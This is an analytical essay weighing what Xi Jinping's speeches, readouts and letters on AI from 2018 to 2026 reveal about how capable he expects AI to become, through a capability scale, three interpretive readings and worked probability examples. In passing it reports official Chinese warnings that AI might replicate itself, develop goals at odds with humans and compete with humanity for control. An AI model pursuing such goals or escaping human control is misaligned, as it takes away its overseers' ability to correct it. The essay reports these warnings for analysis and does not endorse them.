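# What Xi Jinping's remarks on AI reveal about how capable he expects it to become

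## What Xi has said about AI, and what it could show

Xi Jinping has led China since November 2012. Since 2018 he has spoken or written publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) to the Communist Party's leaders, scientists, foreign governments and two American presidents. He has called AI a strategic technology, compared it to the steam engine and electricity, told officials to build more of it, and asked that it stay under human control. He has not forecast how capable AI systems will become in any of these remarks.

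People who study China have tried to work out from Xi's remarks whether he expects AI to become superhuman, meaning better than people at nearly all mental work, or expects something less, such as a technology that makes factories, laboratories and armies more productive. The answer matters to other governments because, if Xi expects superhuman AI soon, he has a reason to race for it or bargain over it.

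### Three offices and several kinds of text

Xi holds three offices. Most of his power comes from his post as general secretary of the Party's Central Committee, which makes him head of the organisation that directs the government. He is also president, the head of state, and uses that title with foreign visitors and at summits. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, he commands the armed forces.

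Xi's office affects whom he speaks for and what he talks about. In a speech to the country's leading scientists on 8 July 2026, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话* (Xi, 2026), he offered congratulations on behalf of the Party's Central Committee and made six points about running Chinese science, the first on organising large-scale research and the last on ethics and safety. Nine days later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he welcomed foreign guests to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on behalf of the Chinese government and people, then discussed global governance. Any difference in how the two speeches treat AI is more likely to reflect the change of audience than a change of mind within nine days.

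Two of Xi's fullest statements on AI come from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen members. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), a translation by a project that covers Chinese technology policy, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu's description of these sessions as lectures to the members by leading experts in a subject. Lu, writing in 2007, thought the sessions also send signals to lower officials, help the leaders reach consensus, make policy easier to carry out and polish the leaders' image. According to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Politburo under Xi has held a session roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting. Each session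 covers a single policy issue and includes a lecture by an expert, a discussion among the members and a speech by Xi.

The study sessions mostly formalize and broadcast views that the leader already holds, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Party staff choose the lecturer for the two-hour event and work with them until the lecture fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. One professor who spoke in 2013 said that he prepared for more than three months. If so, Xi's speech at the end is better evidence of his settled position than a spontaneous reaction would be, but it reveals less about what might have surprised him.

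Some Politburo study sessions come before real action. ChinaTalk's contributor points to a July 2023 session on military governance, held a few months before a purge removed nine generals, and a 2019 session on blockchain, which a ministry quoted in its guidance two years later. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, one in October 2018 taught by the computer scientist Gao Wen and one in April 2025 taught by Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision. No other frontier technology has had two, according to UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), a short timeline on a Taiwanese news site. That is good evidence that AI ranks high among Xi's priorities, but much weaker evidence of how capable he thinks AI will be, since a government can give a great deal of attention to an ordinary industry.

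The public learns about a study session from a readout, the official summary that the state news agency, Xinhua, issues. It reports the speech in the third person ("Xi Jinping stressed", "Xi Jinping pointed out"), and no recording accompanies it. Such a summary can leave out a lot, as the July 2026 speech to scientists shows, because a full text of that speech also exists. In the full text, Xi names AI six times and says that the "double-edged sword" effect of frontier technologies such as AI is becoming more apparent. The Xinhua summary, at least as it appears in HK01's *習近平：中國正從全球科技參與者、貢獻者向開拓者、引領者轉變*, does not mention AI.

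Xinhua often publishes the full text of Xi's speeches at international gatherings. It did so for two speeches he gave in Shenzhen in November 2026, when China hosted APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. He addressed business leaders in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026) and heads of government in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). His private remarks to Donald Trump on the day of the later address are public only as reported speech, for instance in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

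Leaving aside his speeches to the armed forces, these are his main remarks on AI from October 2018 to November 2026:

| Date | Occasion | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout, in English from DigiChina |
| 16 May 2019 | International conference on AI and education, Beijing | Letter |
| 18 October 2023 | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing (launch of the Global AI Governance Initiative) | Speech, full text |
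| 16 November 2024 | Meeting with Joe Biden, Lima | Readout |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout, in English from CSET |
| 29 April 2025 | Visit to an incubator for AI companies, Shanghai | News report; UDN lists the visit |
| 1 November 2025 | APEC leaders' meeting, Gyeongju | Speech, full text |
| 8 July 2026 | National science awards and academicians' assembly, Beijing | Speech, full text and summary |
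| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Speech, full text |
| 24 September 2026 | Talks with Donald Trump, Washington | Spoken remarks and readout |
| 18 November 2026 | APEC CEO Summit, Shenzhen | Speech, full text |
| 19 November 2026 | APEC leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Speech, full text |
| 19 November 2026 | Meeting with Donald Trump, Shenzhen | Readout |

The Party and the government also discuss AI in collective texts such as five-year plans. Xi oversees these, but they are issued in an institution's name and many people help write them, so they are weaker evidence of his own views.

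### A scale of four steps

There is a lot of room between "useful" and "superhuman". Four steps divide it:

1. A technology on the scale of electricity. Economists speak of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and changes how most work is done. People still do the work.
2. Systems that replace much human work. Employers no longer need people for a large share of present jobs, although no single system has to be good at everything.
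3. Systems equal to humans across most tasks. The usual name is artificial general intelligence (AGI, in Chinese 通用人工智能): a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.
4. Systems that surpass humans. This is superintelligence, a system that clearly exceeds the best humans across most intellectual tasks.

Someone who expects superintelligence will normally also expect AI to transform the economy, so a remark that fits step 1 shows only the minimum the speaker expects. When Xi listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the Internet in Shanghai, he committed himself to at least step 1, but he could have said the same thing while privately expecting step 4. To conclude that he expects *only* step 1, one would need a remark in which he names something he thinks AI will not become able to do.

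The difference between steps 2 and 3 also matters, because warehouse robots, translation programs and automated call centres could together put many people out of work without any of them coming near general intelligence. So if Xi worries about jobs, that is a reason to think he expects step 2, but only a slight reason to think he expects AGI. Timing matters too. A leader who expects AGI by 2030 will want quite different policies from one who expects it by 2080, even though both are on the same step.

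In texts from the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" can mean AI in general as well as machines that exceed the best humans. After the September summit in Washington, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Trump's stated reason, that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He was renaming the whole field, including chatbots, and made no claim about machines surpassing humans.

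It is not clear that Xi accepted the name "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that the American announcement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue" in otherwise nearly identical wording. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes, neither confirms nor denies Trump's account. In the Chinese version of the White House talks, as reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Xi uses the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, throughout. Headlines about the two leaders and "super intelligence" are therefore no reason to place Xi on step 4.

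### Expectations, wishes, instructions and warnings

Xi could talk about very advanced AI without predicting it. He might be saying what he would like to happen, telling other people what to do, or warning about what could go wrong. Each kind of remark gives some evidence of what he expects, but some kinds give more than others.

Wishes are the weakest evidence of what a speaker expects, since people often hope for things they think unlikely. Xi ended his Shanghai speech with the hope that AI would become "a mighty force" for human well-being, which either an optimist or a sceptic could have said. A warning shows that the speaker thinks the bad outcome is possible, or at least thinks it prudent to be seen guarding against it, but not that he thinks it probable. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. An instruction is slightly stronger evidence, because a leader who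 orders officials to pursue something presumably believes it is feasible and worth the money.

Most of Xi's sentences on AI are instructions, and the April 2025 readout is typical. In CSET's translation, 12 of the 19 sentences in the account of his speech are instructions, generally phrased with "we must", such as to strengthen basic research, plan computing power, improve AI education and write laws. Some of the other seven praise China's data and markets or the Party's past work. Only a few describe AI itself, as a strategic technology that is changing how people produce and live, as a source of "unprecedented" opportunities and risks, and as a possible public good for the world. None of the 19 sentences is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do in five or twenty years.

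One can still try to infer the belief behind an instruction, but an instruction usually supports more than one conclusion. ChinaTalk's contributor tried this with the same readout. The order to coordinate computing power looked like the kind of national mobilisation that would accompany a push for AGI, while the order to concentrate on applications looked like evidence against any single technological goal, including AGI. Both inferences are reasonable, and the contributor concluded that Xi had signalled no particular emphasis on AGI while plainly treating AI as a top priority.

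The same caution applies to remarks that sound like descriptions. Xi said in Shanghai that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". This is a statement about what AI ought to be, so it doesn't show that he expects a limit on its capabilities. A person would have more reason to insist that AI should be a tool if they feared it might become more than that than if they thought it would remain one whatever anyone did. In the same speech, Xi asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines", which assumes that the machines think in some sense but doesn't indicate how well they think compared with us.

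### Danger is a separate scale

A graver warning from Xi about AI's risks doesn't necessarily mean that he expects more powerful AI, because the danger a system poses doesn't depend only on its capability. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a short program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early Internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines before administrators could contain it. The program escaped his control despite having essentially no intelligence. Chess programs, by contrast, have never been hard to switch off, although they have beaten the best human players for decades.

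The two scales are partly linked. A system that can outwit its overseers is harder to correct, and this is what worries researchers concerned about superintelligence. So when a leader talks about keeping AI under control, he is somewhat more likely to have step 3 or step 4 in mind, though how much more likely depends on what he fears.

In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In the Chinese account that Sputnik carried, the call for human control comes straight after a call to prevent people from misusing AI or using it for malicious ends. Without that context, the English sentence might well refer to machines that resist their makers. Misuse, though, is a danger at every step of the scale, including the lowest, because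 a criminal can do a good deal of harm with a system far less capable than he is.

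## Three readings of the remarks, and where they part

Analysts have read Xi's remarks on AI in three ways. The industrial reading is that he expects a powerful economic technology and cares mostly about how widely it spreads. The frontier reading is that he takes very advanced AI seriously, either as something for China to build or as something that could escape human control. The agnostic reading is that we cannot tell from his remarks which of these is true. Few people hold any of the three in a pure form, and a couple of the analysts below have said things that support two of them.

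Some of these analysts work from Xi's own words, while others work mainly from what ministries, cities and companies do and attribute an expectation to "Beijing". Inferring Xi's own expectations from those actions is risky, because a city government can fund an AGI laboratory without Xi having any view on whether it will succeed.

### The industrial reading: AI as something to spread

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the case briefly in DigiChina's *Forum*, which collected specialists' early comments on the readout of the April 2025 Politburo session. She read it as a call for adoption and applications, in line with the "Four Orientations", a principle Xi introduced in 2020 under which economic value should guide China's priorities in science. In her view, China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by putting AI to use, without racing to AGI. As evidence, she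 cited Beijing's response after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The government worked on market reforms and on making computing power and data easier to get across the country, and did not put its key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. That would be an odd choice if Xi thought one laboratory was about to build a machine that could outthink everybody.

Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the same forum, noted that the readout does not mention language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence, although these had become common subjects in Silicon Valley. She wrote that China's leaders do not want to put the newer issues at the centre, at least in front of outsiders, and "perhaps in their own thinking as well". She did not conclude that Xi disbelieves in AGI.

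An omission like this is weaker evidence than it looks. As Toner herself pointed out, Chinese officials had been writing rules and standards for generative AI, so the leadership plainly knew about language models, yet the readout doesn't mention them either. If the drafters left out something the leadership knew about, we can't infer much about Xi's beliefs from their other omissions.

On the other hand, Chinese businessmen talk freely about AGI, as Chan (2026) points out in *Does China care about AGI?*. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, gave a 25-minute talk about reaching AGI and then a superintelligence that improves itself. So the word is not taboo, and if Beijing were hiding an AGI programme, it would probably have tried to keep such people quiet. That makes the official silence somewhat more informative.

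Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, suggests three reasons for the difference between China's policymakers and its entrepreneurs. Many people in China doubt that present methods lead to AGI. They are also less inclined to believe that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, since Chinese companies have caught up quickly before, for instance in electric cars. And policymakers seem to see AI as similar to electricity, computers and the internet, which make many other activities more productive.

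Most of Chan's evidence comes from state policy rather than from Xi. He sets out what we would expect to see if Beijing were racing to AGI, and compares it with what Beijing had done by February 2026:

- It would have rushed to import as many of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips as possible, but it was cautiously balancing imports against the needs of its own chip industry.
- It would be gathering computing power under central control, but Alibaba and Tencent still ran their own data centres, and the planned national computing network was a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources.
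- It would be keeping its best models secret, but it was promoting open-source models, which anyone can download.

Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in July 2026. But in DigiChina's *Forum* on his Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentioned press reports of possible restrictions on access to some Chinese models. By Chan's own test, such restrictions would be a reason to reconsider.

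Chan's list is a good test of whether China is racing for AGI but a poorer test of what Xi expects, because someone can expect AGI and see no point in racing for it. Chan's second reason describes someone like this, who thinks the Americans may reach AGI first and China can catch up soon afterwards.

The same gap appears in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate that an anonymous author staged in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic points out that when China's industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it put it in the same batch as humanoid robots and the metaverse, and described data centres with 1,024 processors when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The author thought the sceptic won, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short AGI timelines. But "short" meant years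 rather than decades, so Xi would count as a sceptic even if he expected AGI in 2050.

Others hold the industrial reading on broader grounds. The American Enterprise Institute connects the April 2025 readout with the 2024 meeting of China's legislature, where most delegates, by ChinaTalk's account, regarded AGI as a distant goal. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. These claims are about officials in general, and Xi may or may not agree with them. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), he said that Beijing sees AI as something closer to electricity or the automobile, which regulation can manage, and not as a "god-in-a-box". Because Tse works on AI safety, he would be among the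 most likely to notice if Beijing's policies showed a fear of superintelligence.

All of this is compatible with Xi having high hopes for AI. In 2025 Arcesati introduced an English translation of Di Dongsheng's *China’s AI Strategy* for the newsletter Sinification. She contrasted America's pursuit of superintelligence with the Chinese leadership's apparent preference, so far, for adopting AI in specific uses, but she also attributed to Xi a "no less messianic belief" that AI can fix all the country's problems. Di, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, expects great change from AI without counting on AGI. He compares American AI companies to Daoists in search of immortality and thinks superintelligence may never arrive. But he also expects AI to destroy jobs across most professions while creating few new ones, which puts him on step 2 of the scale, systems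 that replace much human work. If Xi thought the same way, he would talk mostly about applications and still expect an upheaval.

### The frontier reading: AI as a prize or a danger

The frontier reading covers both the belief that AGI is worth building and the belief that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Xi might hold one without the other.

The fullest case that China's leaders want to build AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Jamestown argues that China's leaders don't have to choose between applications and AGI, because applications bring growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research opens the way to an AGI that China controls itself. This is a serious reply to the industrial reading. If the two goals support each other, leaders who want AGI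 will also push applications, so their push for applications proves little about whether they want AGI.

Jamestown's evidence is mostly state policy, which it presents as escalating over time. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, included models and theory of AGI in its national AI plan. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to AGI. In 2023 Beijing's city measures provided for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025, with subfields such as brain-inspired intelligence. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

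That is good evidence that many Chinese officials want something they call AGI, but weaker evidence about what the national leadership wants. Chan found one passing mention of AGI in the same 2017 plan, and he notes that the AI+ initiative does not refer to it directly. Jamestown finds AGI in the AI+ plan by treating foundation models (large models that can serve many uses) and AI agents as forms of AGI or steps toward it.

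Jamestown's evidence is weakest on Xi himself. Jamestown concedes that he did not use the term AGI in 2018, but argues that his call for disruptive breakthroughs in theory and methods presupposed it. It then reads his April 2025 speech, given a few months after DeepSeek released R1, as "a tacit endorsement" of the idea that AGI is within reach. But a leader who only wanted better chips, robots and software would also call for breakthroughs in basic theory.

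Xi's remarks are harder to interpret because 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at them. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET start their list of misconceptions about China's pursuit of AGI with this term. In spring 2023 the Politburo, with Xi presiding, called for developing 通用人工智能. A few months later an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term by contrast with specialised AI. Both Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic conclude that the Politburo meant something fairly mundane.

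The passage that Chan translates doesn't fully support them. It also gives "strong AI" as another name for the technology, and describes a system that generalises from what it knows in a human-like way and solves new problems creatively, which is not far from AGI. But the passage is a newspaper's explanation of a collectively written text, and Xi may have understood the word differently or not thought about it much.

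Others who hold the frontier reading start from Xi's concern about AI's dangers. An early attempt was The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), where a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In June 2024 Xi wrote a letter praising the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned of existential risk from AI. In July the Party's Central Committee, at a meeting known as the third plenum, listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and called for oversight of AI safety. A study guide for officials, which by some accounts Xi edited himself, also included a warning against growth that sacrifices safety.

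Only the letter, of these three texts, went out in Xi's own name, and Yao has also done much to train China's scientists, which is reason enough for a president to write to him. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published the same month, Sheehan (2024) was more restrained. He thought safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and the wish for technological progress.

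The April 2025 readout gave this side more evidence, because Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented". In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered this his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Singer inferred from that word, and from the orders for monitoring and emergency response, that the leadership recognises substantial risks from powerful models. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more cautious. They wrote that Xi had named no particular technology or scenario. They thought it "plausible", because Chinese standards bodies and security experts were increasingly discussing the most advanced risks, that the session had covered them, but this was unconfirmed.

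ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor also likened Xi's experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who fear that it could end in catastrophe. Gao Wen, who taught the 2018 session, co-wrote a 2021 paper on security risks from AGI, and Zheng Nanning, who taught the 2025 session, has said that technology has sometimes caused disasters for humanity. Toner, by contrast, took the choice of Zheng, a computer-vision specialist, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in AGI or language models. Concordia leaned toward Toner's view in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, noting that Zheng has rarely discussed large models in public.

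Zheng worries about technology and also comes from outside the booming fields, so his selection gives little support to either side. Gao's paper gives even less. He wrote it three years after he taught the Politburo, so it cannot have been why Party staff picked him.

Concordia also read the slogan that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a possible sign of fear of runaway AI. But it was writing about an April 2025 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, and it found Xi's own readout "more generic". Xi uses the slogan too, but it dates back at least to the 2018 session, so repeating it in 2025 doesn't show a new worry.

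Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, wrote *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) two days after Xi's July 2026 speech to scientists, in which he spoke of a "double-edged sword". Although the speech was generally upbeat, Trivium thought his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". A change in his own words is better evidence than a repeated slogan. But harm that is already apparent must come from existing systems, so the remark leaves open what Xi expects of later ones.

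China's most explicit warnings about superhuman AI come from institutions. In 2025 the country's cyberspace regulator wrote that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself and end up "competing with humanity for control", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan regards this as the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that some may take it as the journal's own view. Given such texts, Xi has very likely come across the idea, but they don't show that he accepts it.

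ChinaTalk's believer argues that people who worry about AI wiping out humanity must think it could become enormously capable. That seems right, but the believer was talking about Chinese "thought leaders" who had specifically named existential risk. We can't draw the same conclusion about Xi from a general warning about risks.

### The agnostic reading: texts that fit too many beliefs

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still think it cannot settle how capable Xi expects AI to become. His speeches reuse fixed phrases, other people help write them, and he gives them to audiences he wants to influence. Each of these facts makes his remarks weaker evidence of what he believes.

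Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, raised the question of motive in DigiChina's 2026 forum. She noted that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, but Xi now gave it a prominent place. One explanation is that Chinese models had come close to the best American ones, so their dangers had become China's own problem. Another is that a country seeking to lead on global AI governance gains by showing that it shares other people's concerns. Lu had in mind people like the 200 or more AI researchers and former heads of state who had called for binding limits on AI. She wrote that it remained to be seen whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". Xi would give much the same speech under either explanation, and neither requires him to expect superhuman AI.

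DigiChina's 2025 forum is a point in favour of the agnostic reading, because its contributors interpreted the same readout differently. Loke concluded that China is not pursuing AGI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, concluded from the readout and from articles in the *People's Daily* that policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided that whatever comes to be called AGI is economically useful and reasonably safe. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read it as a response to Washington, at a time when Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the Americans meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage. If Triolo is right, Xi could mobilise the country in response to an American belief in AGI without sharing it.

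Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, discussed Xi's grasp of economics and technology in Patel's 2025 interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih thinks that on economic questions Xi often seems to work through talking points from an adviser. He thinks Xi cares a great deal about technology because he wants to beat the United States, but that it is unclear how well Xi understands the details. If Shih is right, Xi may have no worked-out expectation about superhuman AI for his remarks to reveal.

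Shih also thinks the Party's leaders worry that somebody, perhaps even somebody inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power, and that they want brakes they can apply. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly holds that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A leader with this fear would talk a lot about control whether or not he expected machines to surpass people.

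But when the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the speeches never contain anything specific, Shih answered that someone who has read thousands of them sometimes finds them "quite revealing". He added that what Xi says after a Politburo lecture becomes policy. So Xi and his staff have good reason to choose his words carefully, and a change in wording probably has a cause, even if we can't tell what it is.

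I would put the agnostic case this way — no single phrase can carry much weight.

Comparing many texts can support stronger conclusions than reading one, because Xi has talked about AI for eight years and to very different audiences. Drafting habits would affect all of those texts in much the same way, while a change of mind would show up only in the later ones.

### How a remark counts as evidence

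A remark is evidence that Xi expects superhuman systems only if he would be more likely to make it if he expected them than if he didn't. He would be just as likely to call AI a strategic technology either way, so that remark isn't evidence that he expects them.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Xi expects superhuman systems (all numbers in this example are invented). We can picture this as 100 possible Xis, 20 of whom expect such systems. When Xi uses a certain phrase in a speech, the analyst keeps only the possible Xis who would have used it.

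| | Expect superhuman systems | Do not | Share who expect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speech | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After a phrase that 60% of either group would use | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| After a phrase that 60% of the first group and 30% of the second would use | 12 | 24 | 33% |

A phrase that Xi is equally likely to use whether or not he expects superhuman systems leaves the analyst's probability that he expects them at 20%. A phrase he is twice as likely to use if he expects them doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability to 33%, so it is still more likely that he does not. The phrase would have to be four times as likely to bring the analyst to even odds.

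The same reasoning applies to silence. Suppose that 80% of the Xis who expect superhuman systems would avoid the subject in public, perhaps to avoid alarming people, and that 95% of the others would never bring it up. After a silent speech, 16 of the first group and 76 of the second remain, so the analyst's estimate that Xi expects superhuman systems falls from 20% to about 17%. With numbers like these, Toner's observation supports the industrial reading only slightly.

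Repeated phrases are the easiest evidence to misjudge. If an analyst starts with a 20% chance that Xi expects superhuman systems, a phrase that is twice as likely if he does would raise it to 33%. A second, separate phrase of the same strength would raise it to 50%. But if Xi's staff copied the second phrase from an earlier speech, it would have appeared whatever he had come to think, and the estimate should stay at 33%.

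Two careful people can also agree about every phrase and still disagree about what Xi expects, because they started from different estimates. Someone who began at 60% would end at 75% after the same phrase that took the first analyst to 33%.

### The points in dispute

Loke and Singer do not disagree about which words are in the readout. They disagree about what sort of leader would be likely to use them, and that depends on some narrower questions:

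- **Authorship:** How much of the wording is Xi's own, and how much comes from drafters, editors and translators?
- **Change over time:** Did his language shift as AI systems became far more capable after 2022, or did he go on using the phrases of 2018?
- **Scale:** Does he ever describe a change larger than the one that steam or electricity brought?
- **Control:** When he asks for AI to stay controllable, is he thinking of machines that escape their makers, or of foreign suppliers, criminals and rivals to the Party?
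- **Other dangers:** Does he warn about AI in graver terms than he uses for other threats to the country?
- **Audience:** Does he tell foreigners things about AI's dangers that he does not tell Chinese officials?
- **War:** Does he want the armed forces to prepare for machines that outthink commanders, or for better weapons and faster information?
- **Work:** Does he treat lost jobs as a passing adjustment, or does he expect AI to replace much human labour for good?

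## How Xi's words are drafted, released and translated

Xi does not write most of his speeches. The Party does not name his speechwriters, but scholars generally think that staff in its Central Policy Research Office and its General Office do much of the drafting, and that ministries send in material on their own subjects. When Xi calls AI a strategic technology, he may well be using words that an unnamed official chose.

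Xi's published speeches are still evidence of what he thinks, because he delivers them under his own name and can strike out anything he objects to, and because lower officials treat them as instructions. A speech therefore shows what Xi is prepared to stand behind. It is much harder to tell which ideas are his own, or which he has thought about at any length. A leader with no opinion on superhuman AI could let a phrase about it pass because it seemed harmless.

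### Copied sentences and set phrases

The clearest sign of collective drafting is that Xi's remarks repeat material from official documents. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, names five fields driving AI forward (mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science) and five new characteristics of the technology, ending with "autonomous operation" (自主操控). Fifteen months later Xi gave the Politburo the same ten items in the same order, according to DigiChina's translation (2018) of the readout.

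The phrase "autonomous operation" in the 2018 speech is very weak evidence that Xi had in mind machines that act on their own. He may have, but his staff could have copied the list, which ends with that phrase, from the State Council's plan whatever he thought of the last item. Xi could also have influenced the plan itself, since the State Council wrote it on the orders of a Party leadership he already headed.

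Xi has used some of this vocabulary for eight years. In 2018 he wanted an economy with "human-machine cooperation, cross-disciplinary convergence, and joint and shared innovation". In Shanghai in July 2026 he used the matching phrases (人机协同、跨界融合、共创分享) to describe AI technologies. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's 2026 forum, connects such words with a vision of people collaborating with machine intelligence, and notes that they are familiar in Chinese AI policy. The vision may be Xi's own. But he was already using the words in 2018, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page, so they can't reflect anything he has learned from recent systems.

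Fixed official wording of this kind is called a set phrase (tifa, 提法). Drafters repeat set phrases unless a senior person wants new wording, because lower-level officials look for changes and treat them as signals. A set phrase can also move between subjects. In April 2025 Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) for AI. In January 2026 he called for the same systems for all "future industries", which include nuclear fusion and 6G. In July he applied the phrase to AI again, with "laws and regulations" added at the front. The useful evidence is what drafters put around a set phrase and when they do so.

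Xi's staff also share wording with the people who write other official documents. On 18 July 2026 the *People's Daily* printed his Shanghai speech beside a statement by the conference's chair. The statement's seventh point contains Xi's list of safeguards and then, word for word, his demand that AI always stay under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Either the same people drafted both texts or one group copied the other. The sentence is therefore China's agreed position, and Xi's repetition of it with Trump in September is very little further evidence of what he privately expects.

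In the same speech he also called for measures against loss of control (失控), but the chair's statement has nothing like this. That makes it a little more likely that somebody chose the word for Xi's speech in particular, though that person may not have been Xi.

Xi sometimes sounds more like himself. In the full text of a 2016 speech on cybersecurity and the internet, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, he tells his guests that he has long wanted to hold this meeting (这个会，我一直想开), praises the speakers who have just finished and says he found them inspiring. In the January 2026 speech, he reminds the Politburo of his earlier remark that leaders who don't follow technology are like the blind men who each felt one part of an elephant. Speechwriters can write "I" too, but since Xi quotes himself on the subject, he probably does care whether officials understand technology. He doesn't say in either passage how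 capable he thinks AI will become.

Xi's January speech came just after a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, but Xi doesn't mention Yu or anything he said. Unless editors later removed references to the lecture, the speech was probably finished before the lecture began. This fits the ChinaTalk contributor's account that the sessions broadcast views the leader already holds.

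### How a speech reaches the public

Xinhua issued the full text of the Shanghai speech on the day Xi gave it. When he speaks to a Party audience, a readout normally comes out within a day or so, and the full text may appear in *Qiushi* months later or not at all. For example, *Qiushi* printed his 24 June 2024 speech to a national science conference, *朝着建成科技强国的宏伟目标奋勇前进*, about nine months after he gave it.

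Some of Xi's remarks come out only in edited collections. In 2020 the Party's history and literature institute published a volume of his comments on risks and emergencies, *习近平关于防范风险挑战、应对突发事件论述摘编*. It contains 404 passages from more than 180 texts dating from November 2012 to July 2020, including internal instructions and notes Xi wrote on documents. The editors say that many of the passages had not been published before. So it is quite possible that Xi has already said something more specific about advanced AI, to a ministry or in the margin of a report, and that it will be published in a few years.

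The drawback of such collections is that editors choose the passages and cut the surrounding text. Articles under Xi's name can also be made up of extracts. *锲而不舍落实中央八项规定精神 以优良党风引领社风民风*, which Southwest Jiaotong University gave its staff to study in June 2025, consists of dated extracts from older speeches, the first from December 2012. A reader who gave that extract the article's date would be wrong by more than twelve years. In a study of AI, an error of that size would place a remark from before the rise of deep learning in the age of chatbots.

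### The gap in the January 2026 readout

Arcesati wrote in July 2026 that Xi "had already sounded the alarm" about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, when he was discussing future technologies in general. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, translated the readout of that session. The only warning in CSIS's translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, is an instruction to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险).

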